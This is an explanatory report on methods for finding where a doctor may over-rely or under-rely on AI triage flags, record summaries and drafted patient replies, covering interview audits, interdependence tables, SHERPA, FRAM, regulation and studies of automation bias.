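The guide by McDermott and colleagues comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government. It contains an interview method called the human-machine teaming knowledge audit. A knowledge audit uses short, concrete examples of decisions to draw out what experienced people know. MITRE's version links the questions to ten themes in the design of machines that work with people, including calibrated trust.

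The guide is designed for a 90-minute interview. The first 30 minutes cover the person's job, the automation they already use and a few challenging incidents, and the remaining hour is for the audit. Several of the audit's questions help locate misplaced reliance, and an analyst could adapt them for the doctor.

| What the interviewer wants to learn | Question for the doctor |
|---|---|
| Conditions in which the AI is unreliable | Are there kinds of message for which the draft is usually wrong? |
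| Signs that something is amiss | How can you tell when the summary has missed something? |
| Knowledge that comes with experience | What have you noticed about the flag that a new colleague wouldn't know? |
| Work that needs close oversight | If a new doctor took over your inbox, which part would worry you most? |

McDermott and colleagues advise interviewers to listen for the information in the left-hand column rather than read it out as a checklist. The question about a new doctor is also useful because a doctor being interviewed may not want to admit that she sends some drafts after a glance, but might readily explain why it would be dangerous for a newcomer to do so.

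After the interviews, analysts sort the answers under the ten themes and turn them into requirements for developers. In one project, on a planning tool for the US Army, an interviewee said that the system should show how confident it was in its recommendations. The team turned this into a requirement that the system show confidence levels and explain how it calculated them, and filed it under preventing under-reliance and over-reliance. The interview doesn't establish whether seeing confidence levels would lead planners to follow good recommendations more often and bad ones less often.

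The audit mainly serves teams that are designing a new system, so the interviewer describes the planned product and asks people how they would use it. Their answers are weak evidence because they are predicting their own behaviour with software they have never seen. When the product is already in use, as it is at the clinic, the questions about existing automation deserve more time. McDermott and colleagues tell interviewers to listen for differences between how designers intended the automation to be used and how people use it. The doctor's habit of searching the inbox for "chest" and "breath" could come up in response to these questions.

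When the MITRE team tried a related set of questions as a written questionnaire, the first few answers were useful, but later ones became shorter and worse. McDermott and colleagues recommend asking the same questions in an interview, where people can expand on their answers and the interviewer can follow up.

### Which effort is worth keeping

Interviews can also help a team decide where to put an AI component. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon studied this question with four experienced call handlers at West Midlands Police in England. They transcribed the interviews, grouped statements about the same phase of work into a diagram and checked the final version with the handlers.

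Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon then separated two kinds of mental effort. Cognitive pain points burden the handler but add little to the quality of the decision, which makes them good candidates for automation. Cognitive value points are moments when the handler's thinking improves the outcome, so technology should support that thinking without replacing it. They told the two apart by looking for uncertainty, and see more scope for automation where it is low and more need for expert judgement where it is high.

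A single step can be a pain point and also require judgement. Early in a call, the handler chooses a category from a preset list, which determines the form to fill in and the questions to ask. Remembering the list is a pain point. One handler said that half the people in the room wouldn't remember the category for an unlawful encampment. Choosing between overlapping categories takes judgement. For example, if a caller reports a beating and the attacker turns out to be the victim's brother, the incident is probably a domestic one.

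The handlers said that most emergencies are obvious and that they usually know within the first minute how urgent a call is. One had known at once from the shouting on the line. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon conclude that automatic detection of emergencies, which had looked like an obvious job for AI, would add little in most cases, although it might help with emergencies that have subtler signs.

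Locating callers was a better use of automation. When the location data is imprecise, handlers search several systems by hand, which takes time and distracts them from supporting the caller. They know which sources to search, so the difficulty is mostly the effort involved. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon recommend automating the search while letting the handler review the result. That review would be a new contact point. A handler who accepted a wrong address could send officers to the wrong street, even though there is little uncertainty about how to find addresses.

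Four interviews are enough to describe a workflow, and all four handlers described the same general one, but four are too few to show how common a habit is or to rule one out. If one handler in four had a particular habit, a random sample of four would miss it about 32% of the time, and a sample of 12 about 3% of the time. McDermott and colleagues set a bare minimum of three to five interviewees for each role and recommend more. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon acknowledge that their handlers came from one police force and want to interview handlers from others. They deliberately chose experienced handlers and accept that newer staff might gain more from the technology.

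The finding about emergencies has another weakness that a larger sample would not fix. It relies on the handlers' own accounts and does not compare their first impressions with what the calls turned out to be. Handlers could honestly say that most emergencies are obvious while missing some, because an emergency they failed to recognise would not feel like one. Their claim is plausible, but recordings of past calls would test it better.

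The finding also doesn't transfer directly to the doctor's urgency flag. A call handler hears every call they grade, whereas the doctor has to choose which message to read next. She might recognise an urgent message within seconds of opening it but still need help finding it among 40 others. Her pain and value points are probably in other tasks. Looking up a medicine on the patient's current list is mostly effort, while judging whether a written reply will do depends on her experience.

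### What users can't tell an interviewer

Hindsight can distort any account of a past decision. If the doctor left an unflagged message until evening and the patient went to hospital, the doctor may now remember being uneasy about it all along. The trust ratings in Dorton and Stanley's interviews have the same problem, because people estimate how much they trusted the AI before an incident after they know what happened, possibly months or years later. An interviewer can reduce the problem by showing the doctor the message and draft as they appeared on her screen and asking what she knew at each point before discussing the outcome.

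Both methods also favour memorable cases. An interviewer who asks for a challenging case or a defining event will hear about dramatic failures and near misses, and little about routine replies. Dorton and Stanley combined their interviews with published cases and a public database of AI incidents, giving 67 incidents, most of which concerned lost trust. They make no claim about how often each problem occurs, and an analyst should not infer frequency from the doctor's stories either. One remedy is to pick some of her recent messages at random and ask the same questions about those. This works best on the day she sent them, since she will remember almost nothing about a routine reply from three weeks ago.

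The most serious gap in interviews is over-reliance that users never noticed. In the invented figures used earlier, the doctor rejected three faulty drafts and sent 27. She can describe the three she caught, but she may never have learned about the others. She would honestly describe herself as a careful doctor who catches the software's mistakes, and better questions would not change her account, because she does not have the missing information. Sometimes the user cannot be interviewed at all. One of the incidents Dorton and Stanley took from the database was the death of a driver who had previously expressed high trust in his autonomous vehicle.

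People can be wrong even about how much they rely on an AI. In research published by National Intelligence University (2023), participants reported relying more on an AI agent's advice when its recommendations were more explainable, but their behaviour showed no such increase. If the clinic added explanations to the flag and the doctor said she now followed it more, the clinic would still need to check whether she did.

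Under-reliance is often easier to find in an interview than over-reliance, because people tend to reject an output deliberately and for a reason. The doctor can explain that she discounts flags on messages from certain patients because those flags have wasted her time before, but she can't say how many of them were right. An interview can supply some of the evidence for each contact point in her work, and the rest has to come from observation or data.

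| Contact point | What the doctor can probably describe | What needs observation or data |
|---|---|---|
| A flag appears | Which flags she discounts, and why | How many of those flags were right |
| No flag appears | Whether she skims the unflagged messages | How long urgent unflagged messages wait |
| The draft is visible while she reads the message | Very little, since it may influence her without her noticing | Whether her advice differs when the draft is hidden |
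| She reads the record summary | What makes her open the full record | How often she opens it, and what the summary left out |
| She adopts the draft's advice or wording | Drafts she rewrote, and what gave the faults away | Faulty drafts that she sent |

Her answers can greatly narrow the search for that data. If she says she opens the record only when a dose looks high, the analyst can start with the drafts that gave an ordinary-looking dose and that she sent unchanged, and compare each with the patient's current prescription.

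## Predicting reliance failures before the system is in use

A clinic still choosing an AI product, or a company still building one, has no incidents to ask users about, but it can already break the task into steps. Three methods turn this breakdown into predictions. Interdependence analysis rates who can carry out each step and who can help. The Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA) lists the ways a person could get each step wrong. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. Their inventors had robots, nuclear plants and accidents in mind, so an analyst has to adapt all three to questions about reliance.

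### Rating who can do a step and who can help

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that when designers split a job into tasks and give each one to either a person or a machine, they overlook the many steps that need both. It defines hard interdependence as when one party cannot complete a step without the other, and soft interdependence as when help only makes the result better or quicker.

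Their interdependence analysis table starts with an ordinary hierarchical task analysis (HTA) in the left-hand columns. Next to each step, the analyst lists what that step requires, such as sensing, knowledge or a decision. In the remaining columns, the analyst uses colours to rate a performer and one or more supporters, then repeats the ratings with the roles exchanged. The colours mean different things for the two roles.

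| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Has to help if the step is to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity | Cannot help |

With the software as performer and the doctor as supporter, part of her table might look like this.

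| Part of the work | Software | Doctor | How she could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how urgent a message is | Yellow | Yellow | Read the message herself |
| Condense the record | Yellow | Yellow | Open the full record |
| Compare the dose in the draft with the current list | Red | Orange | Make the comparison |

The red cell deserves attention first, because no part of the software compares doses. If the doctor doesn't do it, nobody does.

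Once designers have decided which kinds of help to support, they work out the requirements for observability, predictability and directability. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other, the task and the surroundings. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means each can influence what the other does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis, which could steer around obstacles but was unreliable at judging whether it could drive through them. A person could judge that from a picture, so the person had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask for help whenever it was unsure, and the answer had to change the robot's behaviour.

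For the dose, the doctor needs to see the draft and the patient's current list, preferably together. She also needs to know that the software hasn't compared them, since a fluent draft may suggest that it has. Any correction she makes in the reply has to carry over to the prescription she orders at step 6.1. Johnson and colleagues warn against simply maximising all three, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

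They also describe a mistake of their own that bears on over-reliance. Their team entered a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which people remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. To save effort, the team recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it as a script. But the robot could not check its own grasp, and the operator could not check it either because the script ran from start to finish without stopping. After many failures, the team had the script run one step at a time and show each movement in advance. The operator could now spot a bad grasp but still had to abandon the script and record a new one. The arrangement worked only once the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. In five competition runs, the team used 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the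 team recovered each time.

Sending the doctor's drafts automatically would likewise remove the point at which she looks at them. The case is also a reason to be careful about hiding controls that are rarely used. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a convenient on-screen control, yet Johnson and colleagues report that three runs would have failed without the manual control used for the other 1%. A software company that noticed how seldom doctors open the full record might be tempted to hide it behind a menu.

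The team won the competition with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the table caused the win, because the teams differed in much besides their design method. The table also has a more basic gap for predicting reliance. It rates what the doctor is able to check, so it can't predict the evenings when she skips checking a dose.

### Adding trust to the table

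In 2021, Johnson and Bradshaw extended the table to include trust. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024), in *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, object that this extension covers only trust in the performer and that trust is too broad to rate as a single item. For each step, their version considers the person alone, the machine alone, and the two jointly as possible performers. The analyst asks whether each one can do the step, whether they will, and whether external factors such as permissions, resources and surroundings allow it. A "no" to any of these questions rules out that performer. The table then shows which arrangements remain, including those where one party does the work and the other helps.

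In their example, a person makes fries with a kitchen robot. Safety rules forbid the robot to hold a knife, so the person has to chop the potatoes alone. The person refuses to peel them alone, so the robot peels them, either alone or with the person. The person's willingness depends on the task and the role, and the doctor's probably does too. She may be willing to check a dose but unwilling to proofread a paragraph of advice about sleep.

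The added questions separate situations that look identical in the original table. The rows below concern the doctor comparing a dose.

| Situation | Can she? | Will she? | Do external factors allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet afternoon, medicine list on screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quiet afternoon, medicine list three menus away | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Four seconds between appointments | Yes | Perhaps not | No |

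Centeio Jorge and colleagues suggest writing the circumstances into the task in this way so that the user doesn't have to fill in the table again whenever the circumstances change. The rows also need different remedies. Moving the medicine list would help in the middle row, but in the last row the doctor needs time.

Their table also loses detail because every cell is a tick or a cross, and a participant in their evaluation asked for more gradations. Neither a tick nor a cross under "can" suits the draft component, which Johnson's yellow describes much better. Asking whether a machine is willing makes some sense for the autonomous agents that Centeio Jorge and colleagues have in mind, but very little for an urgency flag. A sensible compromise for the clinic is to rate the software by colour and ask about willingness and external factors only for the doctor.

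Evidence for the trust version is thin. After two pilot interviews with pairs of researchers, Centeio Jorge and colleagues gave the table to a focus group of two firefighters and three researchers, who spent 20 minutes applying it to a robot that searches burning buildings. The group liked the structure and thought it would help with planning, but they struggled with the definitions. They argued over whether a person steering the robot by remote control was performing the step, supporting it or sharing it. Nobody tested whether teams that use the table make better decisions.

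### Listing the errors in one step

SHERPA covers what the person might do in more detail. It originated in the nuclear industry in 1986, and analysts have since used it widely elsewhere, including for prescribing and giving medicines. *What kinds of insights do Safety-I and Safety-II approaches provide?* (Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues, 2024) describes how the analyst first produces an HTA and then assigns each step to one of five types of behaviour. Each type has its own list of error modes, with 24 modes in total across the five types.

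| Type | Error modes | A step of the doctor's | A credible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 9 | 6.2 Mark the message as dealt with | She marks it before ordering the blood test |
| Checking | 5 | 5.2.3.2 Compare the dose | She doesn't compare it |
| Information retrieval | 4 | 3.1 Read the record summary | She misses the line about an allergy |
| Communication | 4 | 5.3 Edit the draft | Her edit leaves the instructions unclear |
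| Selection | 2 | 1.3 Open a message | She picks a routine one while an urgent one waits |

For each step, the analyst asks people who know the work which errors are credible. They then discuss each error's consequences, the conditions that make it more likely (performance influencing factors, such as workload or a confusing screen), and ways to prevent it or limit the harm. Many analysts also record whether a later step could correct the error.

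The dose comparison shows how this works for an AI component. Checking has five error modes, and all of them are credible here.

| Error mode | What the doctor might do | What could still catch a wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Check omitted | Read the draft for tone and send it | A pharmacist, if she also prescribes |
| Check incomplete | Compare the dose but not how often to take it | A pharmacist, if she also prescribes |
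| Right check on the wrong object | Compare the draft with the AI summary instead of the current list | Little, if she prescribes from the summary too |
| Wrong check on the right object | Ask whether the dose looks normal, not whether it matches | Little, since a normal-looking dose may not worry a pharmacist either |
| Check too late | Notice the mismatch when ordering the prescription | The doctor, if she writes again before the patient acts |

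Each of these becomes over-reliance only when the dose in the draft is wrong, and in each case the patient then receives wrong advice about a medicine. The middle two rows are the most valuable result of the exercise. In both, the doctor has made a check and would say so in an interview, and a log of her screen time would be consistent with her account.

The recovery column keeps the analyst from assuming that colleagues will catch every error. In the invented figures used earlier, four of every 100 drafts led the doctor to send a wrong medicine or dose. Suppose one of the four leads to a new prescription, which a pharmacist will see, and the other three tell patients how to take tablets they already have at home. The pharmacist could then catch at most one of the four errors.

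Under-reliance fits SHERPA less well. Suppose the doctor checks a draft, finds nothing wrong, deletes it and writes her own reply with the same advice. The checking list has no error mode for this needless redo, because it covers only checks that people skip, botch or mistime. An analyst who wants to record it has to add one. The new error mode should cover rejecting a draft after finding nothing wrong with it, but not the check itself, because the doctor couldn't have known beforehand that the draft was right.

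SHERPA does catch under-reliance when it involves missing or misread information. If the doctor dismisses a correct flag as a false alarm, the analyst can enter it under "information incorrectly interpreted". So the method will tend to find the 35 flags she wrongly ignores and overlook the two good drafts she throws away. The ignored flags matter more here, but in a workplace where people routinely redo good AI work, the standard list would miss most of the wasted effort.

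### Following variation from one activity to the next

In SHERPA, analysts examine steps one at a time and treat each as a success or a failure. Erik Hollnagel first developed FRAM as a model of accidents. It is based on the view that people constantly vary how they work, usually for good reasons, and that trouble can arise when several normal variations coincide.

The unit in FRAM is a function, meaning a purposeful activity by a person, a machine or an organisation. The analyst identifies the functions, describes how each one varies, works out how they affect one another, and looks for ways to monitor and manage the variation. Every function has six aspects, and its output can connect to any of the other five aspects of another function. For the doctor's check of a draft, they might be:

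- Input: the draft reply.
- Output: a reply that is ready to send.
- Precondition: the patient's medicine list is up to date.
- Resource: the full record, and the doctor's attention.
- Control: the clinic's policy on which drafts need a full check.
- Time: the minutes before her next appointment.

The precondition depends on work outside the doctor's own task. Suppose a receptionist updates medicine lists from hospital letters, usually on the day they arrive but sometimes two days later, when the telephones are busy. Most weeks, the delay alone does no harm. But the software writes its drafts from that list, and the doctor checks the drafts against it. If a specialist halved a dose on Monday and the letter is still in a tray on Tuesday, the draft and the list both show the old dose, so the doctor can make every check in the SHERPA table correctly and still send bad advice.

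That failure is easy to miss in a step-by-step analysis because nobody has done anything unusual. It also shows that a person's check adds little protection when it draws on the same source as the AI output. An analyst can look for this by tracing both back to their data and seeing whether they share a source.

A FRAM model contains all the possible variations and connections, and an instantiation is one particular combination of them. The late letter is one instantiation. In another, the clinic's manager might lower the cut-off for urgency flags after a complaint. More flags then appear, more of them on routine messages, and the doctor gradually stops opening flagged messages first. A change meant to make the software safer thus leads to under-reliance two functions away.

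### Two methods on one surgical ward

Sujan and colleagues applied both methods to the same clinical problem, patients who deteriorate after surgery, in a 54-bed surgical emergency unit at an English teaching hospital. In their scenario, nurses read a trigger score off an electronic system to know when to call for help. The scenario did not involve AI, but the score raises many of the same questions as the doctor's flag.

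The SHERPA analysis drew on an experienced nurse, a middle-grade doctor, a consultant surgeon and an outside practitioner. They found credible failures for every step, such as a nurse who doesn't understand the importance of the trigger score. Their suggestions mostly concerned staffing, training, equipment and procedures, and the analyst could link each one to a specific risk.

The protocol sets the times when nurses should measure vital signs, and SHERPA records a late measurement as a failure, but staff interviewed for the FRAM analysis explained that a nurse may delay a measurement to let a patient sleep or to attend first to someone who seems sicker. Doctors who were worried about a patient sometimes asked for more frequent measurements and for an earlier call than the score required. Staff also said that frequent unnecessary alarms led colleagues to respond less.

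SHERPA does not easily account for good reasons to override the trigger score. Staff sometimes decide not to escalate despite a high score because that score is normal for the patient. Sujan and colleagues think an HTA could include such trade-offs in its plans, but only awkwardly. An analyst who left them out would list the decision as an error, when it may be appropriate reliance. The analyst could make the same mistake if the doctor ignores a flag on a message from a patient whose breathlessness she has known about for years.

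FRAM also has drawbacks. Its models quickly become complicated, and its recommendations were broader and harder to act on. They included changing the workspace layout, planning for how a patient's condition might develop, and adding machine-learning prediction tools, which would create new contact points to analyse. Sujan and colleagues see value in using the methods together and do not call either one better.

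The comparison can't settle that question, because one researcher applied both methods and the evidence was very uneven, with four experts for SHERPA and 31 interviews plus a set of workshops for FRAM. Some of the richer detail may have come from talking to more people. For a clinic, the choice probably depends on scope. SHERPA is manageable for the few steps where an AI output informs a risky decision. FRAM is worth the effort when several people's work depends on one output, or when the AI and the person who checks it rely on the same source.

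### Whether another analyst would predict the same failures

A prediction is a poor basis for redesigning software if it depends on who made it. Sujan and colleagues cite Barry Kirwan's 1998 work as showing that SHERPA has good reliability and validity across a number of studies. Those studies predate the AI products in question, and analysts can agree more easily that an operator might skip a valve than on what a doctor will do with a persuasive paragraph. Sujan and colleagues also stress that an experienced analyst's outlook affects the results of either method, since analysts don't follow such procedures mechanically.

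There is even less evidence for the interdependence tables. One member of the Delft focus group was pleased that everyone agreed on the finished table, but they had filled it in together after much discussion, so their agreement doesn't show that five people working separately would have produced the same one. Centeio Jorge and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, of 0.65, but it measures how consistently two people labelled the session transcript, not agreement on the table's contents.

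A clinic can test agreement itself by having two analysts work through the same steps separately. It should avoid simple percentages, which include agreement by chance. Suppose both analysts consider 100 possible errors, each marks 20 as credible, and 12 of those are the same. They also agree on 72 errors that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 84%. Chance alone would produce 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. The overlap is more informative. The analysts marked 28 different errors between them but shared only 12, so either one working alone would have missed eight that the other thought credible.

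Pooling the two lists is an easy improvement, though it adds some false alarms. But two analysts can agree and still be wrong, and if they trained together, they may overlook the same things. The clinic will only learn how good the predictions were by keeping them and comparing them with what the doctor does once the software arrives.

### Where the law asks for such an analysis

Regulators have long expected medical device manufacturers to do something similar, called use-related risk analysis. In its 2016 guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers analyse the tasks users perform, identify possible use errors and trace the harm that could follow. It defines a task as critical if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could cause serious harm, including compromised medical care. This covers both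 a doctor who ignores a correct warning and one who accepts a wrong dose.

The *p* × *c* rule for stopping an HTA takes probability into account, but the guidance advises manufacturers to identify critical tasks by the severity of the harm, because the likelihood of a use error is very hard to estimate before people have used the device. This is a sound precaution for AI components, whose error rates may change with an update. However, the guidance is a recommendation and applies only to medical devices, so it probably doesn't cover a tool that drafts replies about appointment times.

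Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act doesn't prescribe SHERPA or any other method, but a provider that doesn't know at which step a doctor is supposed to check a draft would find it hard to show that she can oversee it.

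These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and the later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Whether either date applies to the doctor's software, and which one, depends on what its maker says it is for and how regulators classify it.

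Article 14 has no matching clause about under-reliance. A provider could document every safeguard against doctors accepting bad drafts, yet never examine why doctors leave correctly flagged messages in the ordinary queue.

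## How over-reliance arises

Once an analyst knows where the doctor could accept a wrong output, they need to explain why she would. Much of the explanation lies in the step itself, and a task table can show a good part of it: how long a check takes, how often it finds a problem, what the doctor has already seen, and which earlier outputs she is building on.

Researchers describe over-reliance with two older terms, automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than the task requires because it usually works. A doctor shows automation bias by adopting the advice in an AI draft without considering alternatives, and complacency by no longer reading drafts closely after a month of good ones. Aviation researchers first described automation bias, according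 to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

### Four faulty drafts

The experiment closest to the doctor's situation is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third failed to address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication, to a stomach bug.

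At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors in the AI-generated drafts, and the average doctor missed two-thirds of them, according to *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of the study. Only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A clinic that treated edits as proof of checking would have counted those doctors as careful.

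All of the doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the blood clot or the sick child when writing unaided. They may also have sent unedited drafts more often than doctors do in practice. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), one study of a live system found that clinicians used 17.5% of drafts at first and sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the software logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. These low rates don't show whether people check the drafts they do use.

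### A check that takes longer than accepting

Verification effort is the time and work a person needs to check whether an output is right. An analyst can estimate it by adding two columns to the table of contact points, one for the time it takes to accept an output and one for the time it takes to check it. The times below are invented.

| Contact point | To accept | To check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 A flag appears | Open the message | No extra time, since she reads the message anyway |
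| 1.2 No flag appears | Do nothing | 20 seconds a message, for 30 messages |
| 3.1 Record summary | Leave the full record closed | 5 minutes in the full record |
| 5.2.3 Dose in the draft | Click "send" | 1 minute in the medicine list |

Over-reliance is more likely where the gap between the columns is wide, so the flag's two contact points carry very different risks. When a flag is wrong, the doctor finds out by acting on it and loses a few seconds. To find a message that should have been flagged, she has to spend ten minutes reading 30 messages, most of which can wait.

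AI drafts take effort to review in real use. Hu and colleagues describe a trial of 10,679 replies in which doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer replies. Another live study found no change in reading or writing time. *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* (Shryock, July 2026) reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, in which AI drafts often ran too long and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that doctors had to catch.

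None of these studies varied the effort of checking while keeping the drafts the same, so they don't prove that doctors skip checks because of the effort involved. That inference is still reasonable, especially when a doctor has forty messages left. It also accounts for why an explanation helps only if it makes the output quicker to check.

### Rare errors and divided attention

Checking also has to seem worthwhile. If four in every 100 drafts had a wrong dose, as assumed earlier, the doctor would find one for every 25 drafts she checked. If an update cut the rate to one in 1,000, she would spend almost 17 hours on one-minute checks for each error she found, and few people would stay alert for that long.

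According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, writing that "the occurrence of automation complacency increases with reliability". Their experiment couldn't test this explanation, because every doctor saw the same proportion of faulty drafts, and at 22% those drafts weren't rare.

More complacency doesn't necessarily mean more harm. If 40 of every 1,000 drafts contain a wrong dose and the doctor misses two-thirds of them, about 27 wrong doses reach patients. If only one draft in 1,000 contains a wrong dose and she always misses it, one does. An improved component can therefore make patients safer even if it makes her a worse checker. The danger is greatest when the component is reliable for most messages but poor for a small group, such as those about children's doses, because she learns from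 the easy cases to stop checking.

The doctor's attention also depends on what else she is doing. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The task breakdown doesn't show these competing tasks, so the analyst should note what else the doctor usually has open or waiting at each contact point.

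### Seeing the answer first

The draft sits under the message, so the doctor may read it before she has thought of her own answer, and then look for reasons to agree with it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the classic demonstration of over-reliance, a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

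| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping the radiologists. In a newer study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the arteries on 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

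Experience thus protected readers fully in one study and only partially in the other. Some of this difference could be due to chance, since the aneurysm study had only 30 readings per group. It may also arise because a mark on a scan directs readers to a spot they can inspect, while a suggested category gives them nothing specific to check.

People may over-rely on an AI system even after being warned that it is unreliable. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice despite such a warning.

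These studies show that wrong advice is hard to resist, but they didn't vary when people saw it. Having people answer before seeing the advice may not keep their judgement independent. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people in the UK, most of them not medical experts, read lists of symptoms and decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They learned at the start that colds are extremely common and dengue is very rare in Europe. For each patient, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

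Each participant worked through 60 cases with each of two AIs. The researchers trained one AI on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases (class imbalance). They wanted to see how this imbalance interacted with people's tendency to give too little weight to how common something is (base-rate neglect). They chose the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

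Advice from the balanced AI lowered the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the skewed AI raised them by more than half. As the session went on, participants working with the skewed AI also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing its advice on the case, apparently because they were picking up its bias. Von Felten and colleagues added this analysis of change over time after registering their study plan, so the finding needs to be replicated.

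Case by case, however, the skewed AI produced less over-reliance than the balanced one and far more under-reliance, even though it shifted participants' answers as a whole towards dengue. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 75% of the time with the skewed AI and 58% with the balanced one. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 12% of the time with the skewed AI and 55% with the balanced one.

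The doctor's drafts could have a similar skew. In the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, some doctors complained that AI replies focused too much on arranging visits. After a few hundred such drafts, a doctor might start thinking of a visit first, even when she has no draft to read. An analyst who checked only whether the doctor changed her mind after reading each draft would miss this shift.

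Over-reliance can also arise when the AI agrees with the user. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms unaided and then reassessed them with AI. When they kept their rating but changed their confidence in it, they did so mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement, and less because they had looked at the image again. Similarly, the doctor may feel surer of a dose because the draft matches what she remembers, though both could be a month out of date.

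### What a fluent draft leaves out

Omissions in a draft reply take a lot of effort to catch, even when the draft is short. The doctor can check a wrong dose against the medicine list, but to notice that the draft never asks whether a feverish child is drinking, she needs her own idea of what a good reply would contain. Forming that idea means doing most of the work that the draft was supposed to save.

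In Biro and colleagues' simulation, the draft about the child with ketoacidosis gave general advice on stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 doctors flagged the problem. But at least 13 doctors missed the misspelt medicine, so the experiment doesn't show that omissions are much harder to catch than misstatements.

Current AI drafts often leave things out. Shryock reports that the drafts in the Dartmouth analysis frequently skipped follow-up questions. The researchers compared AI replies with real ones and tested models including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). In an earlier simulation of 100 cancer patients' messages, which Hu and colleagues include in their review, GPT-4's drafts gave patients more education than doctors' replies did but less often told them what to do. About 7% of those drafts posed a risk of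 severe harm or death.

Fluent writing may make gaps harder to see, because a reply with a warm opening, clear paragraphs and a tidy ending looks complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias, but notes that the studies it found did not test this directly. In a task table, the warning sign is that there is no step where the doctor decides, before the draft appears, what the reply must cover.

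### Errors that pass to later steps

Sometimes an error in an earlier step leads the doctor to accept a wrong output later. If the summary omits a kidney problem and she doesn't open the full record, she may choose a dose at step 4.2 that would be right for a patient with healthy kidneys. At step 5.2, she finds that the draft gives the same dose, and at step 6.1 she prescribes it. Her three decisions are consistent with one another, but they all depend on the summary's omission of the kidney problem.

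An analyst can spot this weakness wherever the doctor checks one AI output against another, or against something she wrote based on one. Software that carries out a series of actions and asks for approval at the end has the same weakness.

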